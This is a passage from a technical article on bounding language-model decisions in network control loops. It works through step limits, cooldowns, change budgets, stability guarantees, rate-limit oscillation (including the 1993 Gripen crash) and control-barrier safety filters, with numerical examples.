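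The smallest usable limit is the total change needed divided by the number of cycles available. In the two-cell example, raising B's offset by 1 dB moved 6 percentage points of load from A to B. Suppose that rate holds, B's offset is at 0 dB, and a football crowd adds so much load to A that 30 points have to move to B. B's offset then has to rise by 5 dB. If the crowd arrives over 20 minutes, the loop has 20 cycles, and a limit of 0.25 dB is enough. If everyone starts using their phones within 4 minutes of the final whistle, the limit has to be at least 1.25 dB. With a limit of 0.5 dB, the loop would need 10 minutes, and A would be overloaded for much of that time.

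The largest acceptable limit depends on how much damage one bad decision is allowed to do. If the operator can accept a mistaken shift of 10 points before the next measurement, the limit can be at most 10/6, or 1.67 dB. A limit of 1.5 dB satisfies both conditions.

Du and Chan (2026) generalize this reasoning in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, a survey of such systems. If changing a setting affects the controlled system by at most *L* times the size of the change, then an error by the model disturbs the system by at most *L* times the size of the error. How far the system strays also depends on the time between calls to the model. This bound is useful only if the error has a maximum, which a language model's raw output doesn't have. The step limit sets one for each cycle. Du and Chan call their result a design template, not a theorem, and name the lack of formal stability proofs as the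 field's central open problem.

Sometimes no limit meets both conditions. If the crowd adds its 30 points in 2 minutes, the loop has to move 15 points per cycle, but the operator accepts a mistake of at most 10 points. Shortening the cycle to 30 seconds solves this by reducing the required change to 7.5 points per cycle, provided that the measurements show the effect of a change that quickly.

The second calculation often shows that a step limit gives little protection over longer periods. Suppose an engineer needs 10 minutes to notice an alarm and step in. A limit of 1.5 dB per one-minute cycle would allow the offset to move 15 dB in that time, which is more than its whole range of −6 to 6 dB. The step limit then adds no protection to the absolute limits. Holding the movement to 3 dB in 10 minutes would require a step limit of 0.3 dB, which is far too slow to respond to the crowd.

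Undoing a mistake also takes time. If the model moves the offset the wrong way for three cycles, the offset ends up 4.5 dB from where it started, and moving it back takes another three cycles after the model detects the error.

A step limit that is too tight can keep the system from reaching its target. In the Ericsson simulation, where software adjusts a minimum data rate for streaming users, the requirement sometimes remained out of reach even after several adjustments. Demirel and colleagues give two reasons: some users' signals were too poor for any adjustment to help, and the guardrails against abrupt changes restricted the adjustments. Among other measures, they propose tracking the share of updates that the guardrails cut. This share is a useful check on a step limit. If the limit keeps cutting proposals in the same direction while the KPI stays poor, the limit is probably too small.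 If it cuts proposals that alternate between up and down, a larger limit would only make the swings larger.

### Different limits for each direction

OLLA's step down is about ten times its step up because overestimating the signal loses a whole block, while underestimating it only loses some speed. A step limit can likewise have two values, a larger one for moves towards safety and a smaller one for moves away from it.

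Deciding which direction is safe can be difficult. It is simple for a shared power supply, where less load is safer. It is harder for a handover offset, because raising B's offset relieves A but can overload B. One workable choice is to measure from a value known to be acceptable, such as 0 dB, and allow changes of 0.5 dB per cycle away from it and 1.5 dB per cycle back. The offset then takes 12 cycles to reach 6 dB and four to return. The code has to stop a returning move at 0 dB. Otherwise, a 1.5 dB step down from 0.5 dB would end at −1 dB, twice as far from 0 dB as the offset may move in one cycle.

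Unequal limits also bias the offset. Suppose the offset is correct at 4 dB, and noisy measurements make the model alternately propose changes of +2 dB and −2 dB. The code cuts these to +0.5 dB and −1.5 dB, so the offset drifts towards 0 by an average of 0.5 dB per cycle. OLLA relies on such a drift, which its formula balances at the target error rate. A language model's control loop has no such formula, so the offset may settle closer to 0 than the traffic requires.

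Increases and decreases can also differ in speed of response rather than step size. In Wang and colleagues' training method, the penalty for failed blocks can rise about ten times faster than it falls. Demirel and colleagues use separate multipliers for raising and lowering a requirement.

### Cooldowns, deadbands and change budgets

A step limit applies to each cycle separately, so repeated steps can still do harm when the dead time, the delay before a change's effect appears, is longer than a cycle. Suppose a cycle lasts one minute and the load figures take three minutes to reflect a new offset. The model raises B's offset by 1.5 dB. In each of the next two cycles, the figures still show that A is crowded, so the model raises the offset by another 1.5 dB. The offset has moved 4.5 dB before the first step shows up in the measurements.

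OLLA has this problem too. If the signal drops by 2 dB while five blocks are in transit, all five may fail. With a step of 1 dB per failure, the correction falls by 5 dB, which is 3 dB too much, and recovering the extra 3 dB takes 27 successful blocks. Wiesmayr and colleagues observed this kind of overshoot in their simulation when a delayed signal report arrived after a drop.

A cooldown prevents it by requiring a minimum time between changes to the setting. The cooldown should be at least as long as the dead time plus the time over which the program averages its measurements. This slows the loop. With a cooldown of three minutes, a limit of 1.5 dB allows only 0.5 dB per minute on average, which is too slow for the crowd that needs 5 dB in 4 minutes. No choice of guardrails avoids this, because a loop can't react to a surge before the results of its actions are measurable unless it takes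 larger steps on less evidence. Demirel and colleagues run their loops at different speeds for a similar reason. The fastest one adjusts the radio link in under a millisecond, and the one above it changes that loop's priorities only once a second.

A deadband is a range of small errors that the loop ignores. Demirel and colleagues subtract the deadband from the measured gap before they calculate a change. In their published example, a gap of 0.08 Mbit/s led to a change of 0.08. With a deadband of 0.05, the change would have been 0.03, and a gap of 0.04 would have led to no change. Their alarm has a similar margin. It starts when the share of poor measurements rises above one threshold and stops only when the share falls below a lower one.

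Shohail and Goswami (2026), in *Closed-Loop L4S-as-a-Service in 5G-Advanced*, put most of these devices into one design, again without a language model. L4S is a technique for keeping internet queues short. In their design, the operator limits how many sessions may use a low-delay service at once. Every 2 seconds, the loop measures the delay that 99% of packets stay within, compares it with a target of 50 ms, and corrects the number of sessions allowed:

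> new limit = clamp(old limit − *K* × (measured delay − 50 ms), 0, maximum)

Here *K* is the number of sessions to remove for each millisecond of excess delay. If each session adds *G* milliseconds, then every update multiplies the remaining error by 1 − *K* × *G*. The error shrinks only if *K* lies between 0 and 2/*G*. Suppose each session adds 0.5 ms, so that *K* has to be below 4. If the delay starts 10 ms too high:

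| *K* | Error after one update | After two updates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 ms | 2.5 ms | settles smoothly |
| 3 | −5 ms | 2.5 ms | overshoots, then settles |
| 5 | −15 ms | 22.5 ms | swings grow |

*G* changes with the network. If the radio link loses half its capacity, the same queue takes twice as long to clear, and *G* rises to about 1 ms. The bound on *K* then falls to 2, so *K* = 3, which used to settle, now produces growing swings. Shohail and Goswami therefore add further guardrails. The limit changes at most once per 2-second window, by a bounded amount that they don't specify. The loop has a 5 ms margin around its target and waits for three poor windows in a row before taking stronger action. If it detects oscillation, it suspends secondary adjustments, such as priority changes, and lengthens the window, for example to 4 seconds.

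The design exists only as a calculation, which assumes that the delay responds fully within the next window. However, a lower limit only turns away new sessions and leaves existing ones running. If sessions last several minutes, the delay stays high and the loop keeps cutting the limit every 2 seconds, to far below what is needed. A cooldown based on session length would be safer.

A language model doing the same job has no fixed *K*. It might respond to a 1 ms error with a small change in one cycle and a large one in the next. A step limit caps the large change but still allows a full step for a trivial error, which is a good reason to add a deadband.

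A change budget limits how much a setting may change over a longer period. It lets the loop follow the crowd while still protecting the network for the 10 minutes an engineer needs to respond. With a step limit of 1.5 dB and a budget of 6 dB per half hour, the loop can make its 5 dB move within 4 minutes, but a model that keeps changing the setting in one direction can move it only 6 dB in that half hour. An offset that started at −6 dB would rise no higher than 0 dB.

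The program can count either the net movement or every movement, regardless of direction, against the budget. If it counts net movement, a model that moves the offset up and down by 1.5 dB all day uses none of the budget. If it counts every movement, the same model uses up its 6 dB in four cycles and has to stop. Counting every movement is usually better, but moves back towards the safe value should then be exempt. Otherwise, a model that uses its whole budget on a mistake can't correct it until the next half hour.

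Smoothing of the kind Wadayama uses is sometimes offered as an alternative to a step limit. It reduces the effect of small random differences between answers, but the size of the first step still depends on the size of the mistake. If the offset starts at 0 and the model keeps proposing 6 dB, a half-and-half average moves the offset by 3 dB, then 1.5, then 0.75, so the largest step comes first. An absurd proposal of 40 dB would move it by 20 dB in the first step. A program can smooth the proposal first and then apply the step limit to the result.

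### A1gent: a step size that software can raise

The most complete set of such limits around a handover offset is in A1gent, the system that Li and colleagues present in *Agentic Open RAN*. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, translates the operator's goal into a policy for three control programs, and one field of the policy is the size of an offset step:

> step = 0.5 + *w* × (1.5 − 0.5) dB

The weight *w* expresses how much load balancing matters compared with other goals. The step is 0.5 dB when *w* is 0, 0.8 dB when it is 0.3, and 1.5 dB when it is 1. Once a second, the load-balancing program looks for a crowded cell next to a quiet one and proposes to move the offset between them by one step. The language model can suggest which pair of cells to adjust first, but it doesn't choose the size of each move. If the model doesn't answer in time, the program uses its own order.

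Moving from 0 to the 6 dB maximum takes 12 steps of 0.5 dB or four steps of 1.5 dB. At one step per second, that would take 12 or 4 seconds, which is too fast to see each step's effect in the load figures. A1gent therefore applies a cooldown to each pair of neighbouring cells and limits the number of offset steps in a given period. It also blocks further handovers of a phone for a while after it has moved. Li and colleagues don't publish values for these limits. With a 10-second cooldown, the move from 0 to 6 dB would take about two minutes with the small step and 40 seconds with the large one.

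A budget that counts steps becomes looser when the steps get larger. Four steps allow 2 dB of movement at the smallest step size and 6 dB at the largest. A budget in dB would allow the same movement at any step size.

A1gent's tuner adjusts the step size using recent KPIs and a log of past actions and their results. If a cell stays overloaded after several offset steps, the tuner makes the step slightly larger. If handovers become too frequent, it makes the load balancer less aggressive or lengthens the minimum time a phone stays in a cell. The system can also smooth these changes. It can let them expire too, so a larger step made for a surge doesn't have to be permanent.

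The rule of enlarging the step when overload persists is questionable, because small steps are only one possible cause. The load figures may be out of date, or the phones in the crowded cell may be too far from the neighbour to use it. In the last case, larger steps push more phones onto a poor signal without relieving the cell by much. The fixed maximum of 1.5 dB limits the size of this mistake.

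Li and colleagues tested A1gent in ns-3, a widely used network simulator, with nine cells and 20 phones. Traffic surged during a simulated emergency and then recovered. They compared A1gent with a standard handover rule that uses a fixed offset.

| Measure | Standard rule | A1gent |
|---|---|---|
| Download rate, 10th percentile, emergency | 0.280 Mbit/s | 0.336 Mbit/s |
| Download rate, 90th percentile, emergency | 2.230 Mbit/s | 1.080 Mbit/s |
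| Samples below 0.1 Mbit/s, first 300 s | 6.4% | 4.9% |
| Download rate, 20th percentile, recovery | 0.298 Mbit/s | 0.370 Mbit/s |
| Incident zone's share of downloads, recovery | 17% | 44% |
| Time a phone stays in one cell, 90th percentile, emergency | 43 s | 53 s |

The slowest phones gained about 20% in speed during the emergency and the fastest lost about half, a redistribution Li and colleagues intended. They also read the longer stays in one cell as a sign of less ping-pong. But they used the 90th percentile, which describes the longest stays, and a phone that bounces between cells produces very short ones. A count of quick returns to the previous cell would have been a better measure.

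None of these results isolates the effect of the step limit, because A1gent also ordered individual phones to move and could switch cells off to save energy, while the standard rule did neither. Li and colleagues didn't run the system with a step fixed at 0.5 dB, or with no limit on the step. The simulation shows that a loop with all these restrictions can still improve service for the slowest users, but it doesn't show whether 0.5 or 1.5 dB is the better choice.

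### Three decibels a minute without a stated ceiling

Salama, Nezami and colleagues (2025), in *Edge Agentic AI Framework for Autonomous Network Optimisation in O-RAN*, let a language model choose the transmit power of a simulated 5G cell once a minute. The permitted change depends on the ratio of signal to interference and noise:

| Signal quality | Permitted change in power |
|---|---|
| below 15 dB | up to +3 dB |
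| 15 to 18 dB | +1 to +3 dB |
| 18 to 20 dB | 1 or 2 dB either way |
| 20 dB or more | −1 to −3 dB |

On days with large events, the system had no outages. A plain language-model agent had outages 3.3% of the time, and a cell with fixed power 8.4%. An outage here means signal quality below 15 dB, which is a strict standard. The table that Wang and colleagues use to choose a data rate goes down to about −4.6 dB, so a phone at 14 dB still has a working connection.

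The full system also had a traffic forecast from a separate neural network, plus event calendars, social media and weather data, so it could raise the power before a crowd arrived. The plain agent saw only current measurements. Salama and colleagues credit the forecasts and the extra information for the result. They don't say whether the plain agent had the same limits on its changes, so we can't tell from the difference between 3.3% and 0% whether the limits had any effect.

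The limits allow repeated rises of 3 dB. Each rise doubles the power, so five in a row multiply it by about 32. The simulated cell starts at 43 dBm (20 W) and could reach 58 dBm (about 630 W) five minutes later. The paper states no maximum. The rules would ordinarily bring the power down again once the signal improved, but heavy interference or a faulty sensor that always reads 14 dB could keep the measured signal below 15 dB for several minutes.

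The system's reward score doesn't prevent this either. It adds 10 points for each unit of improvement in signal quality and subtracts 2 for each unit of extra power. If both are in dB and interference stays the same, 1 dB more power improves signal quality by 1 dB and raises the score by 8 points. A real transmitter would stop at its rated power, but that can be well above the licensed limit.

The unit of the step limit makes a large difference because a limit in dB restricts the ratio between successive power levels, so the allowed increases compound. A limit of 20 W per cycle would also double the power in the first minute, but after five minutes the cell would be at 120 W instead of 630 W.

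### A capped rule against a free model

*Separating Diagnosis from Control* (Zhong, Su and Witbrock, 2026) comes closest to directly comparing capped and uncapped changes, though it is not about network control. It simulates a care home with 30 residents over 200 days. The aim was to reduce loneliness, measured from 0 to 1, by adjusting three settings: the intensity of social events, how lonely a resident must be to qualify for home visits, and the likelihood of a visit.

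In one version, a small language model assessed the loneliest residents every seven days, and a fixed rule turned its assessments into changes of at most 0.05 per update. In another, the model received summary figures and chose the three settings itself, within their permitted ranges but with no step limit. Each version ran with four random seeds, which set up different friendships among the residents.

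| Version | Average loneliness at the end |
|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.717 |
| Model chooses freely within the ranges | 0.687 |
| Settings fixed throughout | 0.674 |
| Rule with capped changes | 0.607 |

The free model did slightly worse than fixed settings, though the difference was within the noise. Its settings moved back and forth, while the rule's settings moved steadily to the ends of their ranges. Zhong and colleagues give two reasons for the rule's success. The first is the cap, which "prevents instability", and the second is that a rule always gives the same answer to the same input.

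The paper's figures don't support the first reason. Changing the cap from 0.05 to 0.03 or 0.08 on two of the seeds gave identical results. The cap appears in the formula for social events, and that setting didn't change in any run. The two visit settings changed by fixed amounts, 0.05 for the probability and 0.02 for the threshold. The size of these steps didn't hold the settings back either. The probability needed only four updates to go from 0.3 to its maximum of 0.5, which could have taken four weeks. But the rule made no change in most weeks, so the probability only reached 0.5 by day 134.

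A simpler explanation is that the rule could only increase the number of visits. In this simulation visits reduce loneliness, and the score doesn't count their cost, so such a rule is bound to do well. Zhong and colleagues didn't test fixed settings with visits at the maximum from the first day, which might have done better still. They also didn't run the free model with each change limited to 0.05, which would have separated the effect of the cap from the effect of replacing the model with a rule.

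## What the two limits guarantee and what they cannot

An engineer can prove what the step limit and the absolute limits do without knowing anything about the language model. But the proof covers only the number in the network's configuration. Operators care about that number's effect on the network, which is much harder to guarantee.

### Two guarantees for any proposal

Write *x*₀ for the setting at the start and *xₙ* for the setting after *n* control cycles. If the program computes every new setting with the two clamps, then whatever the model proposes:

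> minimum ≤ *xₙ* ≤ maximum
>
> |*xₙ* − *x*₀| ≤ *n* × *d*

The first line holds because the outer clamp can only return a value inside the range. The second holds because the inner clamp limits the change to at most *d* in either direction, and the outer clamp never increases it. If the old setting plus the change would pass the maximum, the setting stops at the maximum, which lies between the old setting and the sum, so it moves by less. The same argument applies at the minimum. No cycle moves the setting by more than *d*, so *n* cycles move it by at most *n* × *d*.

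The proof covers even a model that an attacker has manipulated, or one that the provider replaces overnight.

The guarantee holds only if code enforces both limits and the proposal is a number. Python accepts the text "NaN" (not a number) as a numerical value, but every size comparison with it is false. A clamp written as max(−*d*, min(*d*, change)) therefore turns NaN into a full step up, or a full step down if the two arguments of min are swapped. The code should test for NaN before clamping and keep the old setting if it finds it.

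The starting value has to be valid too. Suppose a technician has set the offset to 9 dB by hand. No order of the clamps can then satisfy both limits in one cycle. The program applies the absolute limit last, which brings the offset back to 6 dB, a move of 3 dB and twice the step limit. If it applied the step limit last, the offset would move only to 7.5 dB and stay outside its range for another cycle.

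Finally, the network has to apply each command as sent. If a command to raise the offset from 0 to 1.5 dB gets lost, the program still records the offset as 1.5 dB. When it next sends 3 dB, the network jumps by 3 dB in one cycle. Reading the setting back from the network before each calculation prevents this. Equipment that rounds 1.5 dB to 2 dB can also exceed the step limit, so the limit should be a multiple of the smallest step the equipment accepts.

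### A safe setting in an overloaded network

Suppose each decibel added to cell B's offset moves 6 percentage points of load from cell A to cell B at noon, but only 1 point at night, when few phones are active. With an offset of 0 dB, B's load is 70% at noon and 10% at night.

| B's offset | B's load at night | B's load at noon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 dB | 10% | 70% |
| 2 dB | 12% | 82% |
| 4 dB | 14% | 94% |
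| 6 dB | 16% | 106% |

All four offsets are within the permitted range, but a 6 dB offset that is harmless at night sends B more traffic at noon than it can carry.

The operator wants to protect the safe operating envelope, the set of network conditions that count as acceptable. Suppose this means that B's load stays at or below 90%. At noon, the highest acceptable offset is then (90 − 70)/6, or 3.3 dB. If B's own traffic grows until its load at 0 dB is 85%, the highest acceptable offset falls to 0.8 dB. An operator could set the maximum to 0.8 dB permanently, but the loop could then never make the 5 dB move that the football crowd at cell A required. A fixed maximum high enough to allow that move would let B's load exceed 90% during B's busiest hours.

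The network can also leave the envelope when the offset doesn't change. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) describes a network where one controller reduces active resources to save energy and another manages capacity. Each may have access only to the information relevant to its own goal. If the energy controller switches off half of B's capacity when B is at 48% load, the load rises to 96%. Both guarantees still hold because the offset hasn't changed.

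### A swing that neither limit stops

The loop may never settle, even when every setting is acceptable. Suppose the right offset for B is 2 dB, the step limit is 1 dB, and the range is −6 to 6 dB. The dead time is three cycles, so the measurements reflect the offset from three cycles earlier. In each cycle, a simple controller raises the current offset by 1 dB if that earlier offset was below 2 dB, lowers it by 1 dB if it was above, and leaves it alone if it was 2 dB. The offset has been at 0 dB for some time when the controller starts.

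| Cycle | Offset before | Offset in the old reading | Change | New offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | +1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | +1 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | +1 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | +1 | 5 |
| 6 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| 7 | 5 | 3 | −1 | 4 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | −1 | 3 |
| 9 | 3 | 5 | −1 | 2 |
| 10 | 2 | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| 11 | 1 | 4 | −1 | 0 |
| 12 | 0 | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| 13 | −1 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
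| 14 | −1 | 1 | +1 | 0 |
| 15 | 0 | 0 | +1 | 1 |
| 16 | 1 | −1 | +1 | 2 |
| 17 | 2 | −1 | +1 | 3 |
| 18 | 3 | 0 | +1 | 4 |
| 19 | 4 | 1 | +1 | 5 |

The offset is correct after cycle 2, but the controller's readings don't reflect this until cycle 6, and it takes three more steps in the meantime. It overshoots in the same way on the way down. The state at cycle 19 is the same as at cycle 5, including the three readings still to come, so the offset swings between −1 and 5 dB forever, with a period of 14 cycles. At 6 points of load per decibel, 36 points move back and forth between the cells every 14 minutes.

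Every proposed change is within the step limit and every setting is within the range, so neither guardrail fires and a log of firings would be empty. A smaller step limit shrinks the swing but doesn't end it, because the overshoot equals the step multiplied by the dead time. Steps of 0.5 dB give a swing between 0.5 and 3.5 dB, and the period is still 14 cycles.

A cooldown of four cycles ends the oscillation. The controller moves the offset to 1 dB in cycle 1 and may not change it again until cycle 5. By then the reading shows 1 dB, and the controller moves the offset to 2 dB. In cycle 9 the reading shows 2 dB, and the offset stays there. The drawback is that the offset reaches 2 dB in cycle 5 instead of cycle 2. A cooldown of three cycles is too short here, because the controller then acts just before its last change shows up in the reading, and the offset keeps swinging between 1 and 3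 dB.

The loop also settles if the controller changes the offset by a fixed fraction *K* of the gap in the old reading, as long as *K* is below 2 × sin(π/14), or about 0.445. Without dead time, the limit would be 2. With *K* = 0.25, the offset rises to 2.75 dB and then settles towards 2 dB. A language model may also be able to allow for its pending changes if the history window shows them.

### What input-to-state stability requires

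Control engineers have a standard way to state that a loop settles despite disturbances, called input-to-state stability. Let *e* be the distance between the network's condition and the desired one. A loop is input-to-state stable if *e* always obeys a bound of this form:

> |*e*| at time *t* ≤ (a part that depends on the starting distance and fades to zero) + (a part that depends on the largest disturbance so far)

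The second part must be zero when there is no disturbance. Suppose a loop halves the load imbalance every cycle, while random traffic adds at most 1 point per cycle. After five cycles, an initial imbalance of 30 points contributes less than 1 point, and the random traffic contributes at most 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, or 2 points. If the traffic adds at most 3 points per cycle instead, it contributes at most 6.

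Du and Chan base their design template on this property. They treat the model's answer as the ideal answer plus an error. A fast conventional controller uses the answer as a parameter, such as a target or a weight, until the next answer arrives. If the fast loop would be input-to-state stable with ideal answers, and the model's error is bounded, the network's deviation stays bounded. The bound grows with the error and the time between calls to the model. Each premise needs checking in a real system.

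**The underlying loop is stable.** The swinging loop above does not meet this condition, because it keeps swinging even without a disturbance. The two-cell loop has a more basic problem. No other controller balances the load, so the model has to supply the whole correction. According to Du and Chan, designs of this kind, in which the model issues the control action itself, have the weakest guarantees of any they surveyed.

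Putting a conventional controller underneath the model doesn't guarantee stability, because the model may keep changing the controller's parameters. Two controllers that are each stable can form an unstable loop when the system alternates between them. In a simple, artificial example, cells A and B each have an error. Policy 1 makes A's next error twice B's present one and B's next error zero. Policy 2 does the same with A and B swapped. Either policy alone removes all errors within two cycles. But if A starts with an error of 1 and B with none, and the policies alternate beginning with policy 2, the error becomes 2 at B, then 4 at A, then 8 at B.

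Saccani, Furieri and Ferrari-Trecate (2026), in *Stability-Preserving Online Adaptation of Neural Closed-loop Maps*, give a condition for safe switching. A system's gain is the most by which it can amplify its input, and the designer sets a budget for each update in advance. The program may install a new controller only if:

> gain of the new controller ≤ budget / (gain of the controlled system × present deviation) − 1

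With a budget of 6 and a system gain of 2, a deviation of 1 allows a controller gain of up to 2, and a deviation of 2 allows only 0.5. At a deviation of 3 the limit is zero, and the old controller stays in place. The rule therefore makes it easier to change the policy while the network is calm, although an operator is most likely to want a new policy during a surge. It also requires an upper bound on the gain of the controlled system, which few operators have measured.

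**The model's error is bounded.** Du and Chan assume only that large errors are improbable, and they allow that very large ones may not be rare enough to ignore. They recommend conformal prediction as one way to estimate the error. Suppose engineers know the right answer for 99 past cases, and the 95th smallest of the model's errors was 0.8 dB. The next error then has at least a 95% chance of being 0.8 dB or less, provided that the new case resembles the old ones. At one call a minute, that still permits an average of 72 larger errors a day, and the method doesn't limit their size. A football crowd may also create a case unlike the old ones, and the 95% figure would then no longer be guaranteed.

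The step limit caps the error in every cycle. The largest possible error is 3 dB, which occurs when the right change is +1.5 dB and the model chooses −1.5 dB. At 6 points per decibel, that is a disturbance of 18 points. In the loop that removes half the imbalance per cycle, repeated errors of this size allow an imbalance of up to 36 points. This bound is far too loose to keep B below 90%.

The premise that a small error has a small effect can fail for handover, because each phone switches at a threshold, such as 4.5 dB for the phone in the two-cell example. If the phones of 200 spectators in one stand receive almost the same signals, an offset of 4.4 dB moves none of them and an offset of 4.6 dB moves them all, so a model error of 0.2 dB has the same effect as one of 2 dB.

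**The time between calls is short enough.** The network keeps changing while the model's last answer stays in effect. If A's load grows by 2 points a minute, it rises 2 points between calls made a minute apart, but 20 points if the model fails to answer for ten minutes.

### How a step limit can destabilise a loop

The guardrails are part of the loop, and a step limit can make a stable loop overshoot. Suppose the right offset is 3 dB. In each cycle, a controller measures the gap, adds it to its own previous proposal, and sends the sum as the new target. Without a step limit, it proposes 3 dB in the first cycle and no further change is needed.

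With a limit of 1 dB per cycle, the offset reaches only 1 dB in the first cycle. The controller measures a gap of 2 dB, adds it to its earlier proposal of 3 dB, and proposes 5 dB. In the next cycle it proposes 6 dB. When the offset reaches 3 dB, the proposal is still 6 dB, so the offset keeps rising to 5 dB. It then falls to 2 dB and settles at 3 dB only in the ninth cycle.

Engineers call this build-up of unfulfilled proposals windup. Adding each correction to the actual setting prevents it, as the two-clamp formula does when the model proposes changes. A language model that sees its past proposals but not the values the code applied could make the same mistake.

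A queue can overshoot in a similar way even when the controller has no such flaw, because the amounts drained in successive cycles add up. Suppose a queue is 6 Mbit too long, and a controller sets the amount to drain per cycle equal to the remaining excess. Without a limit, the excess disappears in one cycle. If the drained amount can change by only 1 Mbit per cycle, the queue is still draining when it reaches its target length, and it falls to 3 Mbit below the target before recovering.

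The best evidence of how serious this can be comes from aircraft. Motors and hydraulics can move an aircraft's control surfaces only so fast, which is a physical step limit. *Pilot-Induced Oscillations and Control Surface Rate Limiting* (Klyde, 2022) models a surface that can turn at up to 40 degrees per second and a pilot's command that swings back and forth about every 1.26 s.

- With swings of 5 degrees either way, the surface never reaches its maximum speed and lags the command by about 0.05 s.
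- With swings of 9 degrees, it reaches the maximum only intermittently, and the lag hardly changes.
- With swings of 15 degrees, it moves at full speed almost all the time. Its position traces a triangular wave that reverses only when it meets the command.

The lag in the last case follows from the shape of the waves. In a quarter of a swing, or 0.314 s, the surface can move 12.6 degrees. It reverses when the command has fallen from its peak of 15 degrees to 12.6 degrees, which takes about 0.12 s. The lag has more than doubled with the same equipment. For a step limit in a network, Klyde's result suggests that a limit that fires occasionally does little harm, while one that fires in most cycles adds a substantial delay.

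Engineers also express lag as an angle, with a full swing counting as 360 degrees. The lag is about 14 degrees for the small swings, 33 for the large ones, and 65 for swings of 30 degrees either way. Rundqwist and Ståhl-Gunnarsson (1996), engineers at the Swedish aircraft maker Saab, put the usual reserve in an unstable fighter's control system at 45 degrees. This reserve is the extra lag that the loop can take before its swings stop dying out. Swings of 30 degrees either way exceed it, because they add about 51 degrees to the normal lag.

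A Saab Gripen fighter crashed in this way during a display over Stockholm on 8 August 1993. According to *Rapport ML 1993:3* (1993), from Sweden's accident investigation board (SHK), the pilot briefly moved the stick fully to the right to leave a slow turn. The control surfaces reached their maximum speed, and the aircraft took longer to respond to the stick. The pilot's corrections took effect late and amplified an oscillation. Within about 2.5 seconds, the pitching was too large to stop. The pilot ejected unhurt, but about 15 people reported injuries, mostly minor.

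According to the report, the aircraft had a warning for control surfaces moving at maximum speed, but it appeared only after the aircraft was out of control. The designers had delayed all warnings by about a second to avoid false alarms. Saab also knew that the aircraft could stall like this, but judged the margin sufficient because pilots did not normally steer in a way that would cause it. SHK found this judgement reasonable, but thought the known effects of the speed limit should have led to a deeper analysis. It would be a similar mistake to approve a network loop because the language model doesn't normally propose large reversals.

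Rate limits don't always cause oscillation. Klyde notes that a loop with enough reserve can absorb the lag a rate limit adds, and that an oscillation with some other cause can push the control surfaces to their maximum speed. So when a log shows a step limit firing in alternating directions, the limit may be the cause of the oscillation or a symptom of it. One way to find out is to raise the limit in a simulation and see whether the swings shrink.

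That simulation has to include large disturbances. Andrievsky, Kudryashova and colleagues found sustained oscillations in aircraft models with limits on control speed (*Hidden attractors in aircraft control systems with saturated inputs*, 2017). They call an oscillation hidden when simulations that start close to the resting state do not reach it. A loop can therefore pass every test with a small load imbalance and still oscillate after a large one.

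Aircraft engineers have kept limits on how fast control surfaces move and compensated for the lag. Hess and Snell (1997), in *Flight Control System Design with Rate Saturating Actuators*, even use software limiters to improve performance. FlightGlobal reported that Saab's later software for the Gripen restricts stick movements when the surfaces approach their maximum speed. The network equivalent is to design the controller to account for the limit, so that it doesn't keep outputting changes that the code will cut.

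Aircraft are a harder case than mobile networks. The Gripen is unstable without its computer, which needs the same control surfaces as the pilot, whereas the load in a pair of cells does not usually become unstable on its own. If the load responds at once and the controller proposes changes from the actual setting, a step limit only slows the control loop.

### Filters that check the predicted network

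The two limits don't check the state of the network, so keeping the network within its safe operating envelope takes a different kind of check. A safety filter predicts how a proposal will affect the network and alters the proposal if the result would be unacceptable. One common type uses a control barrier function, a formula *h* that is positive inside the envelope, zero at its edge and negative outside. For cell B, *h* can be the margin, 90 minus the load in percent.

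The filter limits how fast the margin may shrink. For a loop that runs in separate cycles, the condition is:

> *h* in the next cycle ≥ (1 − α) × *h* now

The designer chooses α between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5, the loop may use at most half the remaining margin in one cycle. If the prediction is right, the load can approach 90% but never exceed it.

Among the changes that satisfy the condition, the filter chooses the one closest to the model's proposal. This usually means solving a small optimisation problem in every cycle. Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation*, derive a direct formula for systems that have no time for this. With one setting and one condition, the answer is a clamp whose upper end moves with the load:

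> largest change in dB = (α × margin − expected growth of B's own load) / 6

The 6 is the number of points that each decibel moves. Suppose the model proposes +1.5 dB, α is 0.5, and B's own load is steady.

| B's load | Margin | Largest change allowed | Change applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30 | +2.5 dB | +1.5 dB |
| 78% | 12 | +1 dB | +1 dB |
| 86% | 4 | +0.33 dB | +0.33 dB |
| 90% | 0 | 0 dB | 0 dB |
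| 93% | −3 | −0.25 dB | −0.25 dB |

The last row differs most from an ordinary clamp. Once B is overloaded, the filter lowers the offset even though the model outputs an increase. The two basic limits would have allowed that increase.

The filter needs a model of the network, here 6 points per decibel and a forecast of B's own traffic. Moderate errors in the model do no harm. With α = 0.5, a permitted change should use at most half the margin, so the load stays within 90% unless the true effect is more than twice the assumed one. At 13 points per decibel, for example, the permitted change of 1 dB would take B from 78% to 91%. A smaller α leaves more room for error but slows the loop. The stand with 200 spectators is harder to handle, because 0.2 dB may move a large part of the load, while the formula predicts only 1.2 points.

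Sometimes no change to the offset keeps both cells within the limits. Suppose A and B are both at 89%, and each cell's own traffic is about to grow by 2 points. With α = 0.5, neither may exceed 89.5%. A needs the offset to rise by at least 0.25 dB, and B needs it to fall by at least 0.25 dB. The two cells lack the capacity, and the operator has to do something else, such as turn away new sessions. A valid barrier function must guarantee that an acceptable action exists everywhere in the envelope, so the designer has to find such cases before the loop goes live.

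Dead time can also defeat the simple filter. Suppose phones take three cycles to respond to a new offset. B is at 78%, and two earlier changes of +1 dB have not yet taken effect. The table permits another +1 dB. But the two pending changes will add 12 points to B's load, so a third would bring it to 96%.

A predictive safety filter avoids this by simulating several cycles ahead. It starts from the current state, including pending changes, and applies the model's proposal followed by a backup controller that engineers have already checked. For cell B, the backup might return the offset to 0 dB in steps of 1.5 dB. If the predicted load stays within the envelope throughout, the filter accepts the proposal. Otherwise it corrects the proposal or hands control to the backup. In this example it would reject another +1 dB but allow the offset to stay unchanged, since 78 + 12 is 90%, which is still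 within the envelope.

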